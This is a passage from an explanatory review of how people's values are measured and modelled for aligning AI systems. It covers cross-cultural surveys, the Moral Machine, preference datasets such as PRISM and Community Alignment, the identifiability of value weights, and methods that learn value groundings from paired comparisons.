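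Most of this divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have become more alike. New countries joining the survey do not fully explain it, because values also diverged among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Among those 33, the divergence happened between the 1990s and the 2000s and did not continue afterwards.

This does not necessarily contradict Schwartz and Bardi's finding of broad agreement, because the two surveys measure different things. Schwartz's respondents rate general goals, while World Values Survey respondents judge particular kinds of acts, such as whether divorce is justifiable. People could agree that benevolence matters more than tradition and still disagree about divorce, because they expect it to affect children differently or because they mean different things by benevolence. The World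 Values Survey answers are therefore closer to a ranking of alternatives than to a set of weights.

Although differences between countries have grown, disagreement within countries has shown no general trend, rising in some places and falling in others. Countries with a lot of internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa, tend to have average values close to the rest of the world's, so a country can look typical mainly because its citizens' differences cancel out.

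### Choices between outcomes

For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) used a website where visitors decided who should die when a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone. In one scenario PBS reproduces, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, or hit a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

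Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries. The western cluster covers Europe and North America, and the southern one covers Central and South America. The eastern cluster contains East Asian and Middle Eastern countries with Confucian or Islamic backgrounds. Differences between countries correlated with their institutions and older cultural traits. Some preferences were common across the whole sample. For example, MIT News reports that most people would spare law-abiding bystanders rather than jaywalkers.

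This design has two advantages over a questionnaire. Visitors can't rate every value as supremely important, because every option sacrifices someone. The scenario also states who will die under each option, so when two visitors choose differently, their disagreement is less likely to be about the consequences.

The study also has weaknesses. The participants were people who found the website and wanted to use it, so even a large number of them does not represent their countries. Only 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses. The choices were hypothetical and had no consequences. Each choice also offered only two options, which makes some views hard to detect. For example, a visitor might think that a car should never swerve, whoever is in the way. The people this visitor spares will be a random mix of old and young, so an analyst who looked only at the victims would conclude that the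 visitor gives age no weight. The analyst would be correct in a sense, but would miss the rule that produced the choices.

The clusters are weak evidence that the world contains three moral outlooks, because a clustering method will produce clusters even when the differences between countries are gradual. They also group national averages, so they can hide disagreement within each country.

According to MIT News, the researchers found no marked differences in preferences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion among the 491,921 people who gave such details. Individuals may still have disagreed, because young and old people could have the same average preferences even if each group were deeply split. The finding suggests that demographic details would be a poor substitute for asking people directly.

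### Choices between AI answers

Companies that train language models collect huge numbers of human preferences, which could provide evidence about people's values. Until recently, though, most public datasets didn't record who gave each judgement, so nobody could tell whether two conflicting judgements came from people with different priorities.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people value in an AI model and how they rate models' replies. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. They then opened each conversation with a message of their own, often about their values or a controversial subject, and up to four models replied. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible"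 to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The models are now long out of date, but the results about people are still useful.

Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

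These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a particular answer. For example, someone might say that creativity is very important and then pick the most accurate answer to a question about elections. That person could still be sincere, because the four answers may have been equally creative, or creativity may matter to them only in other conversations. Either way, their survey ratings would have predicted their choices poorly.

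In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy everyone. It is weaker evidence of different value systems, because people with identical priorities may choose more or less at random between two answers that are nearly equally good. They also found that a ranking of the models based on 100 people was very noisy. Longer answers scored higher and refusals scored lower, so some of the ratings reflect presentation rather than values, although these features explained only about 6% of the variation.

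Participants also chose their own topics, so one person's ratings usually concern different questions from another's. In a few cases, participants happened to ask the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, for example. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when people asked the same question.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) identified a different problem, which is that the answers people compare may be too similar. They imagine a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, this disagreement will never appear in the data. In the terms used for the three routes, people never compare the pairs that would reveal the discordance.

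To test this, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked, with one at each end of some value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from the language model Llama.

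The analysis focused on two dimensions that researchers had earlier derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each choice scored 0 for one end of a dimension, 1 for the other and 0.5 for the balanced answer. A person's score on each dimension was the average over their choices. In all five countries, the scores had a single peak around the balanced position, with substantial numbers of people in every quadrant.

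Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, almost all of the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

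Some of the variation among people could be noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if those prompts were split evenly between them, a participant's score on each dimension came from about seven choices. Someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers would have an expected score of 0.5, and over seven choices such scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The scores of people choosing at random would therefore also form a single peak around the balanced position, with some people in every quadrant. Only spread beyond what chance would produce is evidence that people have different priorities.

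Chance also affects the models' scores less than the people's, because each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, about 21 per dimension. That would make the models look more alike than the people even if both groups actually varied equally. However, chance cannot explain why all 21 models lean the same way, which matters more for anyone collecting preferences. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

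They used this second method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. These features make the dataset much better suited to studying individual differences, although a data-labelling company recruited the annotators, and they are less representative than the survey sample.

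### Telling priorities from noise

Ten people who judge the same four answers differently may each have different priorities, or they may share the same priorities and be unsure which answer is best. The only direct way to find out which is true is to ask each of them again.

Suppose people choose between two alternatives, and each person picks the one they prefer with probability p. Someone asked twice will give two different answers with probability s = 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.8, s is 0.32. Two people with identical preferences will also disagree 32% of the time, so a disagreement rate of 32% would not be evidence that people have different values.

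Now let D be the probability that two randomly chosen people really do prefer different alternatives. If everyone is equally reliable and their mistakes are independent, their answers will differ with probability

observed disagreement = s + D(1 − 2s), so D = (observed disagreement − s) / (1 − 2s)

For example, if people disagree with each other 45% of the time and with themselves 32% of the time, D is 0.13/0.36, or about 0.36. Without the repeated questions, this group would look the same as one in which everyone always answers consistently and 45% of pairs really disagree.

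The World Values Survey interviews new people in every wave, so it can show that a country's average has moved, but not whether any particular person's priorities are stable. Having many annotators judge the same prompt does not show this either, because it measures only how much they disagree with each other.

Asking the same person many different questions is a reasonable substitute. A researcher can estimate someone's weights from half of their choices and check whether those weights predict the other half better than the group's average weights do. Community Alignment has enough comparisons per person to try this, and PRISM has fewer. Schwartz's survey measures most of its ten values with several items, so a researcher can similarly check whether a person's ratings of related items agree. There is also some evidence that adults tend to keep much the same order of Schwartz's values over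 long periods, and that migrants largely do too, even though some of their values change after they move.

However, consistent choices don't prove that an annotator holds a particular value. An annotator who always picks the longest answer is also very predictable, as is one who always chooses high numbers on a scale.

### Telling priorities from beliefs

Stable differences can also come from stable beliefs, such as a driver's belief that the motorway is quicker. A person who rates security as supremely important in a survey may care about it more than other people do, or may just live on a dangerous street. Asking again would not show which, because that person would give the same answer every time.

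One solution is to state the facts in the question. The Moral Machine did this by specifying who would die, and surveys in which Swiss rail passengers choose between trains with listed times and fares do the same for more ordinary decisions. This works only if people accept the stated facts. A Moral Machine visitor who suspects that a jaywalker would jump out of the way may spare the law-abiding pedestrian without giving any weight to obeying the law.

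Researchers can instead ask people to judge each value separately, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. If two drivers agree on how safe, fast and costly each road is but still choose different roads, it becomes much more plausible that they weigh those values differently. None of the large surveys described here combines questions about priorities with such judgements about the same alternatives.

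## Do people also disagree about what the values mean?

Two people can both rate security as their most important value and still want opposite laws. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine one person who wants guns to be widely available so that people can protect themselves, and another who wants strict gun control to reduce gun violence. Both would give the same answer for security on a survey of priorities.

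Similarly, in the funeral example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, two mourners may care equally about showing respect while one wears black and the other white. The two meanings of fairness that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take from Osman and d'Inverno can also conflict. Suppose one flatmate does all the housework and the other pays more of the rent. This may be fair if fairness means balanced give and take, but it is unfair if fairness means an equal workload, however much the flatmates care about fairness.

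The gun example is harder to classify. If both people take the value to mean that fewer people should get hurt, they disagree about the effects of guns, and evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. If one of them takes it to mean being able to defend oneself, statistics about shootings may be irrelevant. A grounding would record the same two opposite rankings of the alternatives in either case.

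### Which disagreements can weights explain?

The example of the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing allows a simple test. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give each friend a set of scores and a set of weights, so readers can combine one friend's scores with another's weights and see whether the preferred option changes.

Friend 1 gives the private car 7 on everything, and friend 4 gives it 1 on everything. Friend 2 is the one who thinks he drives badly. Friend 3 scores car sharing higher on power and tradition and gives both options the same score for safety. Their weights for power, tradition and safety are:

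- Friend 1: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2
- Friend 2: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6
- Friend 3: 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3
- Friend 4: 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4

The table shows the private car's total minus car sharing's total, so a positive number means that the private car wins.

| | Friend 1's weights | Friend 2's weights | Friend 3's weights | Friend 4's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1's scores | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Friend 2's scores | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
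| Friend 3's scores | −4.0 | −2.0 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| Friend 4's scores | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

Only friend 2's preference depends on the weights. With his own weights, he prefers car sharing by 4.4 to 3.6, but with friend 1's weights he would prefer the private car by 4.2 to 3.8. Friends 1 and 2 could therefore agree if friend 2 changed his priorities. No change in priorities could make friend 1 agree with friend 3 or friend 4, because they both score car sharing at least as high as the private car on every value.

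Friends 2 and 3 both choose car sharing, but they disagree about which option gives people more power. Friend 2 rates the private car 6 and car sharing 2 for power, and friend 3 reverses those scores. If friend 2 adopted the weights friend 3 gives to each value, he would prefer the private car by 4.5 to 3.5, and the two would no longer choose the same way to travel.

Lera-Leri and colleagues built a larger example from the European Values Study, a survey of attitudes across Europe. They described 34 countries by two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They set each country's weight on religiosity to the share of its people who called religion important. They scored each action from −1 to 1 on both values, using religious people's views of the action for religiosity and non-religious people's views for permissiveness.

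Estonia and Denmark give religiosity almost the same weight, 0.26 and 0.24. But for adoption by homosexual couples, Estonia's two scores are −0.52 and −0.23, and Denmark's are 0.25 and 0.46. The weighted totals are about −0.31 for Estonia and 0.41 for Denmark, and no set of weights could make Estonia's total positive or Denmark's negative.

This is only rough evidence that Estonians and Danes understand religiosity differently. The survey question was whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which is partly a question of fact and is different from whether adoption fits with religious values. Religious Danes also gave answers much closer to those of non-religious Danes than to those of religious Estonians, so something other than religion probably affected both groups. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they use the data to illustrate their method, not to provide realistic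 insights about European values.

### What people name as examples of a value

One way to find out what people mean by a value is to ask them for examples. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales. Each participant was given four values and described situations in which each one mattered, including who was there and what they did. The study covered 23 of the values on Schwartz's list, and between 23 and 44 people in each country answered for each value.

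Few examples were popular even within one country. Across all 23 values, only seven examples came from at least half of the Brazilians who answered for the relevant value. The British sample also had seven, and the Indian sample had none. The popular examples included putting rubbish in the bin, which 21 of 34 Brazilians mentioned for protecting the environment, and making art, which 25 of 44 British participants mentioned for creativity.

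These were also the only two examples with a gap of at least 50 percentage points between countries. Of the Indian participants, 3% mentioned bins and 6% mentioned art.

Some of the smaller differences reflect local conditions. Indian participants mentioned caste when writing about equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences when writing about family security. Other differences seem to be more about the concept itself. Brazilians often described wealth as a good family life, and they understood social power more as social responsibility. If a Brazilian and a British person both rated social power 5 out of 7 in a survey, they might not be rating the same thing.

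Hanel and colleagues expected people in different countries to give different examples, but they found much more variation within countries than between them, which fits the survey results on priorities. Different examples are weak evidence of different meanings, though. If one person names football as an example of a sport and another names tennis, they probably agree about what a sport is. People may also leave out examples that seem too obvious to mention. Hanel and colleagues also had trouble interpreting the Indian responses, partly because most Indian participants were writing in a second language.

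Their second study dealt with the first of these problems by giving 427 Brazilian and 250 British students short descriptions of behaviour, such as "saving water", and asking which of six values each one promoted most. Most of the 138 descriptions came from the first study. A description counted as correctly matched if participants chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilian participants correctly matched 94 of the 138, and British participants 110 of the 137 they saw. The two groups had 86 correct matches in common.

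For example, British participants had rarely mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they recognised it as one. So people in the two countries seem to think of different examples but accept most of each other's.

The Brazilian and British participants differed greatly on five descriptions. 84% of the Brazilians said that travelling promotes pleasure and 13% said freedom, while 25% of the British participants said pleasure and 75% said freedom. Based on these figures, two randomly chosen Brazilians would give different answers about 28% of the time, two British participants about 38% of the time, and a Brazilian and a British participant about 69% of the time. The groups differed even more on "Living your own life and not following the crowd", where 83% of the British participants chose freedom and 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline.

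Matching is easier than ranking, though. Two people may both recognise recycling and home insulation as ways to protect the environment but disagree about which does more good. They would give the same answers in this study but have different groundings. Hanel and colleagues suggest telling people which actions are most effective, since many may think of recycling first when insulation or avoiding short flights would help more.

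The examples of a value that come to mind can also affect behaviour. According to *Value Instantiations* (Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues, 2017), values are more strongly related to behaviours that are typical examples of them than to less typical ones. Someone who cares a lot about the environment may not insulate their house because they have never thought of insulation as an environmental matter. An agent that inferred this person's weights from their spending on the house could wrongly conclude that the environment matters little to them.

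### Beliefs can reverse the effect of a value

Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that a value can motivate an action only if the person believes the action serves that value. Someone who cares about nature and thinks electric cars are good for the environment will tend to like them. Someone who cares just as much but thinks they do more harm than petrol cars will tend to dislike them, and the more this person cares, the stronger the dislike will be.

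They tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,724 online participants, most of them American. After measuring participants' values, they presented three imaginary choices and varied the details at random:

- Participants decided whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job. Some read that he had suffered discrimination, and others that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. The value was concern for equality and justice.
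- They decided whether to share a ride with a stranger. Reviews described the driver either as extremely careful or as someone who seemed to have partied before the trip. The value was personal security.
- They decided whether to take a course. The instructor either expected students to memorise the material or encouraged challenging questions. The value was conformity to rules.

In the first story, people who scored one point higher on equality and justice were 0.46 points more favourable to hiring the man, on a seven-point scale, if they read about the discrimination, but 0.32 points less favourable if they read about the harassment. The effect of security on attitudes to the ride was 0.22 with the careful driver and −0.28 with the other driver. In the third story, the effects were smaller, 0.16 and −0.08, but again had opposite signs.

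Some participants read versions of the stories without these details. In the ride-sharing story, people in this group who cared more about security were less favourable to the ride (an effect of −0.31), apparently because they assumed that sharing a car with a stranger is unsafe.

This is good evidence that even the direction of a person's choice depends on their beliefs about the options as well as their priorities. It is weaker evidence about deeper disagreements over meaning, because the participants had read different facts about the applicant and so could react differently to discrimination and harassment even if they shared the same idea of justice. The equivalent in the gun example is two people who agree about what security is but have read different studies.

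### More specific values

If general words like "security" allow too many interpretations, a more specific list of values might help. Privacy, for example, can mean being left alone or controlling one's personal information. The second meaning is more relevant on social media, so a designer could put that definition on the list.

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, compared lists of this kind with Schwartz's ten general values. The lists were based on comments by Dutch residents in two public consultations, one about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and one about local energy policy. Two groups of three researchers read varied comments chosen by software, and each group wrote a list of values for each topic. The Covid-19 lists included mental health and economic security, and the energy lists included energy independence and landscape preservation.

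The team then asked 72 online workers to label 100 comments on each topic with values from one of the lists. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On both topics, agreement was significantly higher for the specific lists than for Schwartz's values, where it was poor on average and only two values reached even a "fair" level.

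The same workers had found Schwartz's values easy to understand, rating them about as clear as the Covid-19 values and clearer than the energy values, but they applied them less consistently. So the fact that a person finds a value clear is only weak evidence that other people understand it the same way.

Agreement was also low for the specific lists, but differences in how workers understood the values may not be the main reason. One comment read, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." Two workers who understood the values identically could still disagree about whether the writer was concerned with mental health or physical safety. Labelling a stranger's comment is also a different task from judging how well a policy promotes a value.

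The two groups of researchers sometimes divided the same topic into different values. One group's energy list included fairness, while the other's included equal opportunities and regional benefits. The workers applied fairness to many of the same comments as those two values.

When a list of values is short, a disagreement about weights can look like a disagreement about meaning. Suppose one resident calls a wind farm fair because anyone can invest in it, and another calls it unfair because the profits leave the region. If fairness is a single value on the list, they disagree about what it means. If the list instead separates equal opportunities from regional benefits, they could agree that the wind farm scores well on the first and badly on the second, and disagree only about how much weight each should get.

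### Can everyone agree on a definition?

The residents might then disagree about what counts as an equal opportunity. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that disputes about what some concepts mean never end. He begins with an ordinary dispute about whether someone painted a picture in oils or in tempera. Both sides agree about what it means to paint in oils, so they know what would prove one of them wrong. But if they argue about whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree about what a work of art is.

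Gallie called concepts essentially contested if using them properly involves "endless disputes about their proper uses". Art and social justice are common examples. Two of his seven conditions are that the concept must express a positive judgement of some achievement, and that the achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders. Fairness seems to fit both conditions well, because people can accept that need, effort and equal treatment all matter and still disagree about which matters most.

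Philosophers still argue about what Gallie's thesis means and whether any concept satisfies it. A dispute that has gone on for centuries might just be hard to resolve, or the two sides might be using one word for two different things, in which case they could end the dispute by using a separate word for each.

Even if Gallie is right, his argument doesn't apply equally to every value. Two drivers who disagree about which road is quicker or uses less fuel can time the journeys and measure the fuel. Fairness, respect and security are much less likely to have a test that everyone accepts. A city council could adopt one definition of fairness for its budget and apply it consistently, but residents who reject that definition would have no reason to accept the scores as a measure of what they mean by fairness.

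### Why overall rankings cannot separate weights from meanings

Suppose an observer knows only that friend 1 chooses the private car and the other three choose to share. The observer could assume that all four score the options as friend 2 does. Under those scores, anyone who gives power more than a third of the weight prefers the private car, so friend 1 would appear to care a lot about power and the others less.

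That explanation fits all four choices, but it is wrong about friend 3, who gives power a weight of 0.5, more than anyone else in the group. Friend 3 chooses car sharing partly because it scores higher on power. The observer assumed that everyone means the same thing, and so mistook a difference in meaning for a difference in weights.

This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind would not solve it. Any overall ranking, of any number of alternatives, could come from an agent who ranks them in that order on every value, with the same scores each time. Every possible set of weights would then produce that ranking. Without some restriction on what the values mean, we therefore cannot infer anything about the weights from an overall ranking.

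The alternative explanations need not be so extreme. The agent that counts efficiency double gives the city route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. An agent that weights the two values equally could reach the same totals if it had a broader idea of sustainability, in which a trip is also more sustainable if the car spends less time taking up road space. Its sustainability score might be the old score plus the efficiency score, which is −3.8 for the city route and −3.3 for the motorway. Adding the efficiency score again gives −5.6 and −5.4. The two agents' totals match for every other route too, because 2 × efficiency + sustainability is the same sum as efficiency + (efficiency + sustainability).

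An observer could therefore describe the same driver as someone who cares twice as much about efficiency or as someone who cares equally about both values. Watching more trips wouldn't show which description is right, but asking the driver about sustainability alone would. Under the narrow definition, the invented third route is more sustainable than the city route, scoring −1.8 against −2.0. Under the broad definition, both score −3.8.

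The problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer rewards from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The rewards that software learns from someone's best choices may also poorly reflect how that person ranks the options they didn't choose.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises these methods for a related reason. A person may value one outcome only because they believe it will lead to another. A single utility function leaves this out, because it only gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. For example, it could show that a driver likes the motorway, but not that the driver likes it only because they believe it is quick. If roadworks made the motorway slow, the number would be misleading.

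Everyday behaviour often seems to be ambiguous in this way. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, people named two or more values as highly important for 14 of 17 categories of behaviour. An observer of these behaviours would have to guess which value was behind them, or how several values combined. Only three categories, such as watching television for pleasure, had a clear link to a single value.

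### The scale of each value

Because weights depend on units, even agents that rank all the alternatives identically on every value can have different recorded weights. Doubling all the scores for one value and halving its weight leaves every total unchanged:

w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) = w_1 A_1(e) + (w_2/2) × 2A_2(e)

The new weights no longer sum to 1, so the last step is to divide both by their sum. This makes every total larger by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

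If the sustainability scores double for the driver with weights of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability, the sustainability weight falls to 1/6 to compensate. Dividing both weights by their new sum, 5/6, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The driver still prefers the motorway, scoring −2.16 against −2.24. If the sustainability scores were halved instead, both weights would become 0.5. The same driver could therefore appear to care four times as much about efficiency as about sustainability, or equally about both.

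This becomes a serious problem when a researcher compares people. Suppose two drivers have the same recorded weights, 0.8 and 0.2, only because the researcher used the original sustainability scale for the first driver and the doubled scale for the second. The first driver takes the city route, because 0.8 is above the switching point of 0.73. The second driver, the one from the previous paragraph, takes the motorway.

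Some comparisons become meaningful when everyone shares one fixed scale. On the original scale, the first driver weights efficiency four times as heavily as sustainability, and the second driver weights it twice as heavily. On the doubled scale, these ratios become eight and four. Each ratio depends on the scale, but the first driver's is twice the second's on both, so a researcher can say that the first driver cares more about efficiency, relative to sustainability, than the second does.

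Speed and fuel can be measured on a fixed scale, in minutes and litres. Safety and respect have no obvious unit, and giving everyone the same numbers to choose from may not make their scores comparable. Some of the difference between the friends could come from how they use numbers. Friend 1 uses only 1 and 7, while friend 2 stays between 2 and 6. If friend 2 had used the ends of the scale for power, giving the private car 7 and car sharing 1, he would have switched to the private car once power had a quarter of the total weight, instead of the third needed under his actual scores.

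Asking people which of two options is safer avoids this problem, because the answer contains no number. The answers can reveal that two people rank the options differently for safety, but not how much safer one option is. Somebody still has to choose a scale and use it for everyone before weights are meaningful.

A study therefore has to fix a scale and ask people about each value separately. The methods for building a shared grounding use those answers to check how well the grounding fits each person's judgements.

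Asking about each value separately works only if people can keep their answers separate. Someone who already wants the private car may be inclined to call it safer, more traditional and more empowering. Friend 1, who gives it 7 for everything, could be doing this. If so, his scores reflect his preference, and a researcher could learn very little from them about what he means by safety. One precaution is to ask about each value before participants know what choice they will have to make, but this may not help with people who drive to work every day, because they have probably already chosen.

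## How can a shared value grounding be built and tested?

A navigation app needs a safety score for every road before it can use the weight a driver gives to safety. A designer can write a rule for the score, experts can work one out, or software can learn it from people's judgements.

### Writing the grounding by hand

The quickest way to build a grounding is to have a designer write it as a rule. For their simulated road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could score efficiency and sustainability directly from time and fuel. Comfort has no obvious measure, so they scored faster roads as less comfortable. Rules like these are easy to read and cover every road, including roads nobody has driven on. But many drivers find a motorway more relaxing than a street full of junctions, and the comfort rule would be wrong for them.

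In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues asked experts instead. They discussed the four principles of medical ethics with three doctors from the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona over several months in 2023 and 2024.

They treat beneficence (doing the patient good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) as values about consequences. The score depends only on how the patient's condition changes:

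alignment = G(g_1(c_1, c_1′) + ... + g_n(c_n, c_n′))

Here c_i is the patient's state on criterion i before the treatment and c_i′ is the state afterwards. The function g_i scores the change, and G turns the sum of these scores into an alignment score. The doctors helped choose the criteria, which include frailty, discomfort and the ability to do everyday activities. In the simplest version, each g_i subtracts the later number from the earlier one and G returns the sum unchanged, so a fall in discomfort from 2 to 0 adds 2. The designer has to reverse the scale of any criterion on which a higher number is better.

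Agreeing on the functions was harder than agreeing on the criteria, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues left the exact functions to a larger study. One difficulty is that a value like beneficence has components that must themselves be weighted. If an operation relieves a patient's pain but leaves them unable to walk alone, its beneficence score depends on how much weight pain relief gets relative to independence. Two doctors could give beneficence the same weight relative to the other principles and still disagree about the operation.

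Autonomy is a duty in their scheme, so they define it by norms. Staff must inform patients about the implications of treatment (unless patients would rather not know), respect their wishes, and not coerce or persuade them. Each norm scores 1 if staff follow it and 0 if they break it. One suggested way to combine the scores is a weighted sum.

This suggestion fits badly with the idea of a duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that disrespecting a patient's directives is never acceptable in terms of autonomy. But with equal weights, a doctor who explains everything, applies no pressure and then operates against the patient's wishes would score 2/3. Multiplying the three scores would give 0, which seems closer to what they mean.

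They found no clear norms for the fourth principle, justice, which also concerns people other than the patient. After months of work, they had a general form for two principles and a list of norms for the third, all reflecting the views of three doctors. They propose using a questionnaire to have many doctors and nurses judge invented patient cases, then using software to search for the function that best fits the answers.

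Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies offer a more general structure here. As Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe them, a taxonomy records how value concepts relate to each other and how important each one is, and links them to measurable properties. For example, road safety could branch into passenger safety and pedestrian safety, with pedestrian safety measured by the number of crossings without lights. Someone still has to supply the branches, their importance and the measurements, but setting them out makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, because a critic can object to any one of them.

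### Learning the grounding from comparisons

Software can also learn a value's meaning from examples, though recording what someone does when trying to be as safe as possible may not be enough.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a choice among three actions, a, b and c, to explain why this fails. If the person always picks a, any scores that rank a highest will fit, however they order b and c. The order of b and c matters as soon as there is a second value. A driver who also cares about speed may reject the safest road because it is very slow, and then needs to know which of the other two is safer.

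Their method therefore asks for comparisons:

1. Show someone two alternatives and ask how they compare on one named value. Repeat this for many pairs, and do it separately for each value.
2. Have a neural network give every alternative a provisional score A(e), based on features such as travel time.
3. Convert the two scores in each pair into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the network to bring these numbers closer to the person's answers, and repeat.

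The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

p(e over e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A(e) − A(e′))))

The value of p depends only on the gap between the two scores, and equal scores give 0.5. The motorway beats the city route by 0.8 on sustainability, which gives about 0.69, and the city route beats the motorway by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives about 0.57. Statisticians usually read p as the probability that a person will choose e. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues read it as a strength of preference in their single-agent experiments, so 0.57 means slightly better and 0.99 means much better.

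In the fourth step, the network minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is the person's answer on the same scale from 0 to 1. For any one pair, the loss is lowest when p equals y. An answer of 0.69 therefore leads the network to a gap of 0.8.

If the person only says that the motorway is more sustainable, y is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no particular gap fits best. A consistent person's yes-or-no answers can determine the order of the alternatives but not the distances between them.

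Inconsistent answers do produce a definite gap. If 69% of a group choose the motorway, the best fit is again 0.8. However, that number reflects how divided the group is, so if everyone agreed that one road was very slightly safer than another, the fitted gap would be enormous.

Graded answers avoid this problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true scores and training succeeds, exact graded answers recover those scores up to an added constant for all the alternatives compared. The comparisons must link every alternative to every other, either directly or through other alternatives. If the score is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen alternatives are enough to recover it for every alternative. For example, four routes would be enough if roads are described by fuel, time and comfort.

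People can't report that one road is "0.69 safer" than another, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings and using them in the formula in place of the scores. The result depends heavily on the rating scale, so the designer has to decide how much difference one point represents. Ratings of 5 and 4 give 0.73, and ratings of 7 and 1 give 0.998. On a scale from 1 to 100, ratings of 56 and 50 also give 0.998, though most people would call that a small difference.

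### Tests in two simulations

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the firefighter and road-network simulations, where they knew the true scores and could check the learned scores against them directly.

The firefighter's scores depend on context. Evacuating people always fits well with proximity (saving lives), but it fits less well with professionalism when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. The network had to learn such rules from 10,000 graded comparisons of action sequences, across 1,200 possible states. It had 7,000 comparisons for the road network.

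They then drew 1,000 random pairs of sequences, combined the values using several sets of weights, and checked whether the learned grounding ranked each pair the same way as the true grounding. The rankings matched for 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in the firefighter simulation, depending on the weights, and for every pair in the road network.

The road network was the easier test because the model's three inputs (fuel use, comfort cost and travel time) were the same quantities that define the three values. The model only had to learn which input matched which value.

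With the grounding in place, the second task was to work out each agent's weights from its behaviour. The software tries some weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

In the firefighter simulation, every learned weight was within about 0.002 of the true one. The weights were less exact in the road network because fuel use and travel time are correlated, but the learned value system still ranked at least 95% of random pairs correctly for each of the ten types of driver.

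These results are good, but people would be much harder to learn from than the simulated judges, which gave exact graded answers and never made a mistake. The software also worked out the weights from each agent's complete decision rule, whereas a real navigation app would have only a sample of trips. Most importantly, a single true grounding generated all the answers, so the experiments show that the method can recover a shared meaning when there is one, but not whether a group of people has one.

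### Measuring the fit with coherence

In a group, people may judge the same pair differently on the same value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well one grounding fits them all with **coherence**. For a value v and a group of agents J, it is

coherence(v) = 1 − (1/|J|) × Σ_j d_j

where d_j is the discordance between the grounding and agent j's own comparisons on that value. Every agent counts equally, however many comparisons they made. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over the values.

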